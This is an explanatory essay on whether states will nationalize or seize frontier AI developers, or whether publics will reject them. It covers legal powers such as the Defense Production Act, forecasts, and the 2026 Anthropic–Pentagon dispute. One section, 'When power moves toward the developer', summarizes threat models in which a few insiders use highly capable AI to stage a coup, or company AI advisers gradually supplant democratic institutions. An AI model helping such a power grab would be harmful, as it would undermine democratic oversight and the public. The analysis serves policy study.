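# Political singularity: whether states will seize powerful AI developers or the public will reject them

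## What is meant by seizure and rejection of an AI developer

"Political singularity" is a loose label for the claim that once a company building the most capable AI systems has technology that can decide wars or people's livelihoods, governments and voters will intervene before it has carried out its own plans. Seizure means that a state takes control of the company because its technology matters to national security. Rejection means that a population that feels threatened withdraws the permits, votes and business the company depends on.

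The term "political singularity" has no settled meaning and no founding text. The word "singularity" comes from "technological singularity", which the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) used in *The Coming Technological Singularity* for the moment when intelligence greater than ours starts to drive progress and "our models must be discarded". A political singularity is also a break past which old expectations fail, but its cause is how people and governments respond to AI.

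The closest published term to "political singularity" is "social singularity". The philosopher Jedlička (2026) proposed it in *Why do we need social singularity?* for a break in society caused by people expecting very powerful AI, whether or not it has arrived. Expectations have a similar effect in a bank run, where customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail, even if it was solvent before they did. Likewise, a legislature can ban an AI system, or an army can demand one, before anyone has built it.

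Jedlička counts a response as a political singularity only if it is strong enough to redirect how companies develop AI or how governments govern it. Protest or slow regulation does not qualify by itself. This threshold is worth keeping, because without it every hostile poll or new reporting requirement would count. Jedlička's argument is conceptual, though, and uses history mainly for illustration. It offers a definition and some mechanisms but does not estimate how likely a political singularity is. Jedlička allows that the reaction might halt AI, or that people might ignore the warnings and the technological singularity might follow anyway.

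Vinge thought AI progress would continue even if every government understood the danger and feared it, because the military and economic advantage is so large that a country that forbids the technology only lets someone else get it first. If he was right, public rejection in one country will not stop AI. Governments could still seize developers, however, because a government that finds the advantage so compelling has a strong reason to want the technology in its own hands.

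One reason to expect politics to act first is the common worry that a company could gain abilities associated with sovereign states, such as advanced cyberweapons and sophisticated intelligence analysis, without the democratic checks that states have. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the AI systems that companies use internally, describes this worry. A forum post, *Governments will take control of AGI before it’s ASI, right?*, argues that governments do not have to build such a system to control it, because they still have "a monopoly on force". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human mental work, and ASI is artificial superintelligence.) On the public side, Leicht, in *The AI Takeoff Political Economy*, considers the whole AGI project badly exposed to political risk and compares it with nuclear power, whose growth in the United States stalled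 after the accident at Three Mile Island.

Calls for state control are weak evidence that it is coming. Adam Thierer, who opposes it, writes in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution eventually brings demands for central management or even state ownership. If he is right, people would be making these demands now whether or not states were going to take control.

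### What the companies hold

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. A developer's resources determine what a state could take from it or what the public could deny it.

An AI developer's most valuable possession is its model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model. Unlike a steelworks, weights can be copied, so a government could take a copy and leave the company with the original.

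Compute, meaning the chips and data centers that train and run models, is much harder to carry off, and much of it belongs to someone other than the developer. Anthropic is the clearest case because it published its finances in 2026 in an S-1, the filing a US company makes before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and that its signed leases that had not yet begun at the end of June came to about $321.4 billion. A state that took over Anthropic would therefore mostly be taking over a company that rents its compute.

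Readings of Anthropic's S-1 filing differ on the total size of its compute commitments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts them at roughly $800 billion, and the company's money on hand at $131 billion. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives the lower figure in the title, presumably because the two writers count different contracts. Forlini also reports that Anthropic plans to set up its own data centers, so it may not keep renting from others.

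The cloud companies that rent computers to AI developers have some power in the meantime. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay in the foreign-policy journal The Cairo Review, suggests that developers, cloud companies and governments may end up sharing control over the release of models, because a handful of cloud companies provide the machines for training, running and securing them.

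A government that seizes a developer has only limited control over its staff, because researchers can resign. The Cairo Review warns that a nationalized Chinese developer could fall behind if it lost its best researchers, even with privileged access to the state's compute.

Who speaks for the company also matters. Anthropic's founders hold a special class of shares that, on Mowshowitz's reading, lets them largely run the company indefinitely. Together with the employees, they can also overrule the trust that the company set up as a check. For now, acting against the owner's will at Anthropic would therefore mean acting against the founders. Buying ordinary shares on the stock market would not give someone the founders' power.

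### How far a state can go

Nationalization ordinarily means that a government takes ownership of a private company. People who write about AI policy use "soft nationalization" for a slower process, in which the government leaves ownership alone but gradually gains control through reporting duties, contracts, access rights and a say over releases. There is a practical case for expecting the soft kind. Google DeepMind, for example, is part of a much larger business, and a government has little reason to take over all of it if a contract can get the government what it wants.

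An essay in the Cairo Review makes a similar distinction and treats formal seizure as the far end of a continuum. Positions along it depend on who has custody of a model, who can use it, who authorizes its release and who has final authority. The essay predicts that the United States will move through stages, which can serve as a four-step scale.

At the lowest step, the state monitors developers. They report what they are training, and officials test the models. President Biden's 2023 executive order is an example. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president put defense orders first and direct some private production, to require developers to hand over safety-test results and information about large computing clusters. A government could monitor developers more closely by stationing inspectors inside the company, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at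 nuclear power plants.

At the next step, the state decides which models a company may release and to whom, and perhaps which ones it may train. Similarly, drug makers cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. For AI, The Cairo Review lists restrictions on releasing model weights, schemes that give access only to trusted users, and a government say over models with dangerous abilities in biology or hacking.

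The United States had no formal system of permission in mid-2026. Under an executive order from June, developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to a new model before its release. According to The Cairo Review, AI executives reportedly believe that officials expect early access and continuous consultation regardless. Also in June, the Commerce Department went further and used export controls to make Anthropic shut down its two most capable models for 18 days. *Silicon Valley Needs Washington After All* (2026), in The American Prospect, recounts the episode. Early access can easily lead to government control over releases, because an official who finds something alarming in a model a month before launch will ask for a delay.

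The third step is direction, in which a government can require a company to act, in addition to the power to block its actions that permission provides. The company might build models for classified work, give the state first use of its computing capacity in a crisis, or move selected models into secure facilities. In return it might get priority for chips and electric power. Defense contractors already work under many of these arrangements and remain private companies.

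The state takes ownership of the developer only at the last step. The Cairo Review describes this as a crisis option for when the earlier stages have failed, and notes that a takeover would raise questions of compensation, liability and constitutional law that nobody could answer quickly. It argues that the United States is not close to formal nationalization, but that soft nationalization "is already underway".

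That judgment depends on how broadly one defines the term. Regulators inspect banks and approve medicines, yet hardly anyone would say that the state has half-nationalized either industry. The line between regulation and soft nationalization is unclear, and a writer who wants to find soft nationalization will always find some. The best test is probably how much discretion officials have. A drug maker can find out in advance what evidence the regulator requires, and it can challenge a refusal in court. If officials decide case by case about a few named companies, with no published standard, those companies are much closer to working under orders. By this test the June shutdown counts as more than regulation because, according to The Cairo Review, cloud companies, intelligence agencies and White House officials seem to have improvised the decision.

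The Chinese government can already steer AI developers through model registration, cybersecurity reviews, government purchasing and the allocation of compute, so it has less need to take ownership of them. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering". Counting only takeovers would understate the state's control over Chinese developers.

The scale measures how much a state controls but not whether the company agreed, and seizure depends on both. Seizure means that a state takes decision rights over a developer's models, staff or facilities against the owner's will, with or without taking ownership. A government can therefore seize the power to give or refuse permission without owning any shares, and becoming an owner with the existing owner's consent is not seizure.

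### How far a public can go

Public rejection means that a population withdraws the consent a developer needs. It too comes in degrees.

| Step | What people do | What the developer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike | Tell pollsters and neighbors that they distrust the company | Goodwill |
| Local vetoes and refusals | Block a data center, boycott a product, strike against its use | A site, some sales, time |
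| Legal limits | Get legislators or courts to restrict building or particular uses | Markets, speed, freedom of design |
| Ban or forced break-up | Get a government to outlaw the work or split the company | The business in its present form |
| Physical attack | Damage facilities or hurt people | Safety, and possibly staff |

People can dislike an AI developer without rejecting it, just as they tell pollsters they dislike many companies but keep buying from them. A developer has to plan around that dislike once the issue becomes salient, meaning that it affects what people do and not just what they say when asked. A voter who distrusts AI but chooses a candidate based on grocery prices has not rejected AI developers in this sense.

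Physical attack fits the scale badly. It comes last because it is the most severe, but it may be the weakest evidence of public opinion, since one person can set fire to a building while everybody else is indifferent or appalled, whereas a ban needs a majority somewhere. We can judge public consent after an attack mainly by whether neighbors, juries and politicians condemn it or make excuses for it.

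The public will be divided too. Jedlička expects some people to grow attached to AI systems that keep them company or look after them, and these people may campaign on the systems' behalf. Others will feel that the same systems limit their freedom and will push back, as people tend to do when they think a choice is being taken from them. Rejection could therefore come from an organized minority, against a majority that is content or doesn't care very much.

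Governments impose legal limits and bans as well as seizures, but these measures differ in who controls the models afterward. After a seizure, the models still run and the state decides what they do. After a ban, nobody in that country is supposed to run them, and after a forced break-up, several smaller companies do. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium on data centers, but it was vetoed. The moratorium would have given the state no power to use AI for its own purposes, so it belongs on the scale of rejection.

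### Three cases that strain the definitions

The first case is a government that takes a stake with the company's consent. According to The American Prospect, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, chose to give the US government a 10 percent stake in the chipmaker by converting subsidies into shares. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has reportedly suggested a 5 percent government stake in each of the leading AI companies (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Such stakes are formally at the top of the scale because they involve state ownership. But Intel's deal is not a seizure, because the company agreed to it and a shareholder with a tenth of the votes cannot decide what a company makes without support from other shareholders. That judgment would change if the shares carried a veto over releases and the company had sold them under threat.

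Informal requests are harder to classify. In 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to delay the full rollout of its model GPT-5.6, and OpenAI complied, although the June order had disclaimed any compulsory licensing. Read literally, the definition excludes this case because the owner agreed. But OpenAI's agreement means less because it had seen the Pentagon declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military uses.

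Whether OpenAI's compliance counts as seizure depends on whether the government would have stopped the release if OpenAI had refused, which outsiders can seldom find out. The workable rule is to count quiet compliance as soft nationalization at the permission step and reserve "seizure" for cases in which an owner refuses and loses. This rule will miss some real seizures, because owners who believe a government's threats will give in before it has to carry them out.

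A town may refuse a data center while its residents go on using chatbots. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data center projects in the first quarter of 2026, by The American Prospect's count, and many of the opponents surely use AI at work or at home. This is consistent, because the noise and construction traffic affect the town, while a chatbot works just as well from a building three states away. The residents have rejected a site, which is little evidence of whether they would support a ban on the product.

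A local refusal to host a data center still counts as rejection, at the second step, because a developer needs land and power at least as much as it needs any particular customer. The refusal may affect another company first, since developers rent much of their compute, and a single refusal may only move the data center to the next county. Whether a series of refusals meets Jedlička's bar depends on how many other places will accept one. Local votes will have redirected AI, even though nobody voted on AI itself, if developers have to train smaller models or train them later because they cannot find enough sites.

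### When power moves toward the developer

Seizure and rejection both take power away from a developer, whereas in a coup by a developer, the company or a few people inside it take over the state. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how a few company executives or government officials could stage a coup by gaining exclusive access to AI that is very good at designing weapons, planning, persuading people and breaking into computers. An ordinary coup needs many human conspirators, any of whom may refuse or talk. *AI Behind Closed Doors* points out that a small group with enough capable AI systems could do without them.

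A seizure takes the AI systems away from the company, but it might give a handful of officials the exclusive access that Forethought worries about. In that case, the seizure would have prepared the way for a coup from inside the government.

Developers can also gain power without force. The American Prospect argues that technology companies have found partnership with the state to be the best way to extend their own power, so a contract that looks like soft nationalization may also increase the company's influence. *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes a possible future in which companies use "oracular" internal systems to advise governments and gradually replace democratic institutions as the place where society makes its decisions. Officials might then have every legal power over the developer, including ownership, and still do whatever its model recommended.

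## The argument that states will take control

The prediction that a state will seize a frontier developer depends on five premises:

1. Frontier models give whoever controls them a decisive military or intelligence advantage.
2. A government will not leave a private company with a veto over such a capability.
3. Officials will see this in time to act.
4. The government can take control without ruining what it takes.
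5. Cheaper measures, such as contracts, licenses and inspections, will not do.

Only the last premise is about ownership. If it is false and the other four are true, the government wants the final say over the models, knows that it does, and is able to get it. But it has no reason to buy out the shareholders, because it can achieve soft nationalization by licensing releases or by writing contracts that give the army first use. If frontier models are merely useful, the government can buy them as it buys trucks, and the rest of the argument hardly matters.

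### Who makes the case

The best-known version of this argument is in *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In the chapter *IV. The Project* he predicts that the US government will end up in charge of building superintelligence, because nobody in Washington will leave it to "a random SF startup". He thinks a private company cannot keep its model weights from Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should command what he expects to be the most powerful weapon in the world. He also doubts that ordinary regulation can keep up when the situation changes every week and an ambiguous test result might justify delaying a training run.

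Aschenbrenner describes his main claim as a prediction, and says he would almost never favor heavy government involvement in an industry. He also doesn't insist on strict nationalization. He says developers might "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) merge into a joint venture with cloud companies and the government, and deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. This arrangement would count as direction on the four-step scale of state control, one step short of ownership. Whether it would also be a seizure depends on how voluntary the merger was.

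Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, put more weight on espionage. They work at the firm Gladstone AI and spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals and researchers at the leading developers. They conclude that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading US developer, so the United States has no real lead until those developers are secure. Aschenbrenner treats a government project as inevitable, whereas Harris and Harris examine how one could succeed or fail and leave open whether to start it. The published version redacts many details, so outsiders cannot check some of the most alarming claims.

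During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, Sam Altman wrote that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", as David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute recounts in Open Forum's *Gods and demons*. Altman was giving an opinion rather than a prediction, and his company, OpenAI, had just signed its own defense contract. Wroe's reason for the view is that a democratic state answers to its people while a company answers mainly to its investors, and if AI can improve itself, one company might turn a small lead into one that nobody can close.

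Two other warnings from 2026 are about what developers say and do in public. *Palantir CEO's rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company* (Gioino, 2026) reports a warning from Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, a company that sells data and AI software to the military. Karp told a conference in March that an industry that expects to take everyone's white-collar job while refusing to work with the military will bring nationalization on itself, because left and right will agree on that even if they agree on nothing else. By June, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports, Karp thought "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize". Karp has a business interest in the issue because Palantir's military products run on models such as Anthropic's Claude, so a developer that refuses military work can hurt Palantir's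 business.

David Sacks, who had by then left his post as the Trump administration's AI czar, also blamed the chief executives' public statements. He said Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had hyped the risks and predicted huge job losses, then retreated from those predictions too late to repair public trust. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, reports that Sacks could "almost" support Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to take half of the big AI companies as a punishment for this. But he opposed the bill because he feared that a government with its own AI would use it to watch people and control what they read.

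The Sanders bill suggests that the five premises are incomplete. It would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI firms, payable in shares, and give the public voting rights and board seats. If Congress passed it over the companies' objections, it could amount to a seizure that had nothing to do with military advantage. The national-security argument describes one route to state control, and Karp and Sacks are mostly worried about a different one.

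### Aschenbrenner's dates

Aschenbrenner expected the next shocking jumps in AI ability by 2025 or 2026 and a somber mood in Washington around "26/27". By "late 26/27/28" the project would be under way, with a few hundred researchers at a secure location. The leading developers would merge, and Congress would appropriate trillions for chips and power.

The government alarm that Aschenbrenner predicted has come roughly on time. He guessed that a model able to hack critical systems might cause it, and in 2026 Anthropic kept its model Mythos from general release because of its skill at offensive hacking. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization", which The Cairo Review reads as an early sign of contingency planning. But the government project that Aschenbrenner predicted has not started, and the leading developers are still separate companies. In September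 2026 OpenAI was preparing to release Astra, the first model it had rated "critical" for hacking ability, and the government's review of it was still voluntary, as Axios reported in *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

His forecast runs to 2028, so it has not failed yet. The bigger problem is that he left the form of the project so open. If a set of defense contracts would count, the forecast can hardly fail and may already have come true. A fairer test would be whether the leading developers merge or move their core researchers to one guarded site.

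### Whether the advantage is decisive and who can veto its use

There is good evidence that frontier models are useful to militaries and intelligence agencies. The Cairo Review cites reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles US electronic spying, used Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. According to Gioino, the Pentagon confirmed that an Anthropic model was key to its preparations for the 2026 strike on Iran.

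A decisive advantage is a much stronger claim, since it means that the side without the technology loses. Aschenbrenner and the Harrises base it on superintelligence, which did not exist when they wrote. They also worry about theft, and if China can copy the weights of any American model, an American lead lasts only until the next theft. That is a reason to guard the weights, but it also makes it harder to argue that the United States has a decisive advantage now.

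Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons because the chips that train AI also run video games and medical imaging. The Cairo Review takes his objection as a warning that the comparison can be self-fulfilling. When a company describes its product as close to a weapon and withholds it from sale, officials will tend to treat it as a weapon. Officials' belief in the advantage may be enough to predict a seizure.

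*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) contains the boldest version of the claim about vetoes. It holds that every dual-use technology (one with both civilian and military uses) that changes the balance of state power has come under government authority "in national security applications". That qualification limits the claim, because a government can insist on deciding how its own forces use a technology without taking over the company that makes it. Aschenbrenner himself points out that Boeing may sell stealth fighters only to the government but sells airliners to anyone.

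A developer's veto is also weak when a competitor will sell something similar. In *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, Duffy calls the Pentagon's supply-chain designation of Anthropic in February "a power play aimed at destroying the company". Shortly afterwards the Pentagon had a deal to use OpenAI's tools for classified work. It could punish Anthropic without taking it over because it could buy from another developer. The pressure to seize a developer would be much greater if one were far ahead of the rest, or if they all refused together.

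Companies can also persuade a government to leave them their veto. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, describe how AI firms lobby, threaten to move abroad and make whole economies depend on them. Their example of dependence is Singapore, where technology contributed 17.7 percent of GDP in 2024. The threat to leave is probably weaker in the United States, which has export controls on chips and models. Companies there may influence the terms of state involvement instead. Lichtenberg reports that Altman was privately proposing a government stake to officials well before Sanders announced his bill. A company that helps design the state's share in it will presumably try to keep control of the decisions it cares about.

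### Whether officials will see it in time

In April 2025 the US government knew little about what the developers were doing. A former researcher told Harris and Harris that it "doesn't really know what's going on in the labs", and they heard repeatedly that some developers filter what they tell officials. US agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies, but China's spies do, so the Harrises think the Chinese government may at times know more about OpenAI's progress than the US government does. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that the one binding federal rule aimed at frontier developers, Biden's reporting requirement, was no longer in force by then.

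Aschenbrenner answers that governments can act drastically even when they act very late. In late February 2020 the mayor of New York was encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks an inattentive government will stay inattentive. It is less convincing as evidence that a late takeover would succeed. Officials can close theaters by decree, but to take over a developer they need people who know which models, machines and staff to secure, so a late seizure is more likely to ruin the developer.

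Officials can see more of what developers are doing now than when the Harrises wrote. By mid-2026 developers were giving the government early access to models, and Anthropic had engineers working inside the NSA. That makes a timely response more likely and gives officials less reason to take over a company just to learn what it is doing.

### Whether a government could run what it took

Adam Thierer's essay for the R Street Institute argues that state control of AI developers would not work. He says markets discover good designs by letting many firms try and fail, while officials who co-own a developer would have to choose which designs to fund and would then protect their choices. He cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to set US airline routes and fares, as a warning. President Carter appointed the economist Alfred Kahn to help fix the agency, but Kahn found the airlines' hold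 on it so strong that he wanted to abolish it. Thierer adds that the Trump administration has already used its special stake in US Steel to keep an unprofitable plant open, and he expects officials with a stake in AI companies to interfere with the models' outputs. He also thinks America would lose ground to foreign competitors.

These are good reasons for a government not to seize a developer, but weaker evidence that it won't. The officials who kept the steel plant open got what they wanted, and some politicians would count influence over a chatbot's answers as a benefit. Lost innovation makes a seizure less likely only if officials foresee it and care, and it would probably show up years after the crisis that led them to act.

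Losing staff is a more immediate danger, because a state project would give researchers new reasons to resign. Aschenbrenner expects a secure project to involve extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. The Harrises report that a large fraction of frontier researchers at American developers are Chinese nationals, whom a security agency would be reluctant to clear.

The people who studied a national project most closely did not want the government to run it. The Harrises consulted energy, defense and security specialists, including some inside government, and most thought the government would manage the project poorly day to day because AI moves too fast for its hiring and spending rules. The Harrises would limit the responsible department to high-level supervision and to checks on security, control of the AI and the chain of command. They also doubt that the government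 could pay for the whole project. The big cloud companies were expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of federal discretionary spending, so the Harrises would let private investors keep earning returns from the project's models.

### Whether cheaper measures would do

A government can gain the final say over AI developers in several ways while private owners keep their shares. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* describes one in which the state uses compulsory contracts under the Defense Production Act to gather so much compute that nobody else can train a frontier model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership of allied governments and companies with first access to the most advanced chips. Private developers could join it or build smaller models, and the number of frontier projects might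 fall from about four to one. Governments can also use export controls, which *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) discusses among their existing means of control. The June shutdown of Anthropic's models showed how quickly export controls can work.

Some of these measures are easy only for the government. A developer that can buy chips only through a state project has lost most of what it would lose through nationalization, though its owners keep their shares.

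The best argument that measures short of state control will fail is about security. The Harrises toured a data center with former special forces operators, one of whom thought that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component. The site's security lead said repairs would take at least six months. Blocking the attack would cost a few hundred thousand dollars, so an inspector could simply order the work. Other weaknesses are harder to fix. Teams studying existing data centers have provisionally concluded that they cannot be secured against foreign intelligence services, and the Harrises think protecting new ones would also require offensive spying, which companies are not allowed to do. Even so, the state can build and guard a facility and let a private company work in it. The Harrises themselves expect a public-private partnership.

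### The choice as an inequality

The premises can be put together as a rule for a government that weighs costs against benefits. It should seize a developer if

p × L > C + Y + K

where p is the chance that access by contract fails, L is the loss to the state if it does, C is the compensation it must pay, Y is the output lost because the seized company works less well, and K is the political cost. How much compensation the law would require is a separate question.

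Suppose, purely for illustration, that seizure would cost $1 trillion in compensation, $0.5 trillion in lost output and $0.3 trillion in political costs, for a total of $1.8 trillion.

| Situation | p | L | p × L | Seize? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer honors its contracts | 10% | $5 trillion | $0.5 trillion | No |
| The developer refuses important uses | 50% | $5 trillion | $2.5 trillion | Yes |
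| The same, after a law lets the state direct the developer | 15% | $5 trillion | $0.75 trillion | No |
| The same law, with far higher stakes | 15% | $50 trillion | $7.5 trillion | Yes |

In the third case, the government gets most of what it wants through the law, so taking ownership is no longer worthwhile and the argument supports only soft nationalization. The fourth case is close to Aschenbrenner's view, in which superintelligence makes the potential loss so large that even a small chance of losing access justifies almost any sacrifice.

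Seizure can also fail, because the researchers may resign and leave the state with the company but not the capability. If the chance of this is q, the state gains only (p − q) × L from seizure. With q at 20 percent, the gain in the second case is $1.5 trillion, which no longer covers the cost. In the fourth case, seizure is more likely to fail than the law, so it increases the expected loss, and higher stakes increase it further. Aschenbrenner's appeal to enormous stakes therefore works only if the government is less likely to lose the capability by taking the company than by regulating it.

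Karp's and Sacks's warnings mostly concern K. If voters hate the developers, a politician loses little by seizing them and might even win votes. The inequality can then favor seizure even if the models and the military's needs stay the same.

### Events that could bring a seizure closer

The Cairo Review lists four triggers that could move the US government toward running developers' operations or taking them over, and five conditions under which the Chinese government would consider harder measures. Each trigger and condition makes at least one of the five premises more plausible.

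| Country | Trigger | Premise it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A model crosses a recognized threshold in hacking, biology, AI research or strategic planning | The advantage is decisive |
| United States | Regulators learn too late of a training run or release, or cannot evaluate it | Officials see it in time; cheaper measures will not do |
| United States | The military comes to depend on frontier models | No private veto |
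| United States | China makes a breakthrough, a rival pairs frontier models with its forces, or a big loophole opens in controls on compute | The advantage is decisive; for the loophole, cheaper measures will not do |
| China | A developer becomes indispensable and resists state guidance | No private veto |
| China | A model causes a serious safety or political incident | Cheaper measures will not do |
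| China | War or acute crisis, for instance over Taiwan, or sanctions that threaten compute | The advantage is decisive |
| China | US or allied developers cross a dangerous threshold while China depends on private firms with other incentives | The advantage is decisive; no private veto |
| China | Developers escape state control of compute through offshore clusters or foreign cloud services | Cheaper measures will not do |

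Late discovery counts against the premise that officials will see the advantage in time. But officials who have just been surprised will also conclude that voluntary reporting does not work and ask for more power.

None of the nine makes a government better at running an AI developer. In the inequality, they make losing access more likely or more harmful, but they don't reduce the chance of a botched takeover and may increase it by rushing the government. War might be an exception if patriotism kept researchers from leaving. The Cairo Review expects Beijing to start with tighter licensing and control of compute even when one of its conditions holds, and to formally nationalize a firm only if those tools cannot manage it.

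Two of the four US triggers have already partly happened. Mythos was an early version of the capability threshold, and military dependence has begun.

### What forecasters expect

The forecasting site Metaculus opened a question in June 2025 on whether the US government will "take control of any US AI company or project before 2029". In October 2025 the forecast was 20 percent, based on 82 forecasters. An undated Metaculus listing shows 23 percent from 58 forecasters and is probably earlier.

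Prediction market odds were higher. Octagon AI, which publishes analyses of such markets, reported a price of 40 percent in June 2026 for the government taking control of an AI company or project before 2030. One extra year can hardly explain so large a gap, but the market price also came after the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic, and the two groups may mean different things by "control". There is very little forecasting data on soft nationalization. Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* (2024) shows 75 percent for "soft nationalization" of any frontier company, but from only three forecasters.

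*The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives the most detailed estimates. It surveyed forecasters and subject experts on how likely a US government-led project was to build and acquire a level of advanced AI that the study labels AIR-10. The forecasters' average was 28 percent and the experts' was 40 percent. Participants were very unsure, with an average 90 percent confidence interval of 11 to 61 percent. They thought the most likely form was a government-led consortium, at 14 percent, followed by a single private contractor at 9 percent, a government laboratory at 4 percent, a nationalized company at 4 percent, and legal compulsion of a private company at 3 percent. They therefore thought that a government project, if it happened, would probably hire the developers or join with them.

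## What the law lets governments take

US law gives the president strong powers to order services from an AI developer or stop it from selling them, but no clear power to take over the whole company unless Congress acts first. A government that wants lasting control needs the model weights, the running service and the people who can train the next model, so each legal power should be judged by how many of these it could deliver.

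### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act is the main law that lets a president compel private companies to act for national defense. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes its three surviving parts. Title I lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III provides financial support, such as loans, subsidies and promises to buy. Title VII contains definitions and miscellaneous powers, including the power to set up voluntary agreements with industry. The original 1950 act also allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that part lapse in 1953.

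Presidents often use the Defense Production Act. Trump invoked it in October 2026 to raise oil output (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*). Grabow (2026) complains in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, that the act has become "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention". But Grabow's complaint is mostly about subsidies, which companies take willingly, so the act's frequent use is little evidence of how well it would work against a developer that refuses.

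Most of the Defense Production Act expires on December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it again. Congress had already moved the date from January to September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). One line in a stopgap spending bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), set the December date. Trump signed the bill on September 2. A few provisions, including the one on voluntary agreements, have no expiry date, but the priority power does.

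A long lapse seems unlikely, because a House committee voted 41–0 in April for a bill that would extend the act to 2031. The bill would also confine the priority power to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. That limit is weaker than it sounds, since the president declares national emergencies. As of August, nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

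Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company must accept a priority order for something it normally supplies and fill it before its other orders. Willful refusal is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. A company may refuse if it does not supply the item or if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale. The government could therefore probably demand first use of a model that is already on sale, or of a cloud company's chips. It would be harder to demand the weights of a model like Anthropic's Claude, because Anthropic sells access to Claude and keeps the weights. Government lawyers could reply that the act's definition of "materials" includes some technical information, but it covers only information "ancillary" to the use of a product, and the weights are the product itself.

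Rationing compute would require additional steps. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president must first find that a material is scarce and critical to national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption to the civilian market. The statute requires these findings for controlling a material's general distribution among civilians, so they would matter if the president wanted to divide up the country's AI chips, but probably not for a single contract.

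### Whether the act can force a company to change a model

This question became urgent on February 24, 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei and threatened to use the Defense Production Act unless Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Anthropic would not allow its models to be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the answer depends on exactly what the government demands, and that the statute's ambiguities help both sides.

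The first possibility is that the Pentagon wants the existing model without the contract's limits on use. Either side could win that dispute. The Pentagon can argue that it is ordering a product Anthropic already sells, while Anthropic can argue that the limits are part of its regular terms of sale and that a buyer who rejects them has not met those terms.

The government's case is weaker if it wants a model with the refusals trained out, because that model does not exist. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by jhallard, a former technical worker at a frontier developer, points out that it is unclear whether the government can compel a company to make a new product, even a ventilator or a mask. Nobody can specify a retrained model's behavior in advance the way they can specify a mask, so the two sides could argue for months about whether the company had complied. The government's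 best reply is probably that Title I also covers services, and that developers adapt models for customers as a service. The company could then raise the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech, but courts have not settled whether a model's trained behavior counts as speech.

Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), lawyers at Jones Walker, say the threat was probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in US history. Some experts told the AP that using the law this way would be unprecedented and could bring legal challenges. No court had to decide, because by that Friday the administration had apparently dropped the threat and moved to exclude Anthropic as a supplier. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports a strong Defense Production Act, said that using it against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it, according to Bloomberg Government's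 *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

### Powers to exclude, forbid and keep secret

Supply-chain exclusion bars a company's products from federal systems or contracts, so the government loses the service without gaining the model weights or staff it would want from a seizure. The order against Anthropic did include a six-month transition in which the company would keep serving the military, according to Lawfare. The statute that the Pentagon uses for its own systems also fits the case poorly, because it defines supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system, and Anthropic is an American supplier that openly refused certain uses. Anthropic said it would challenge the order in court.

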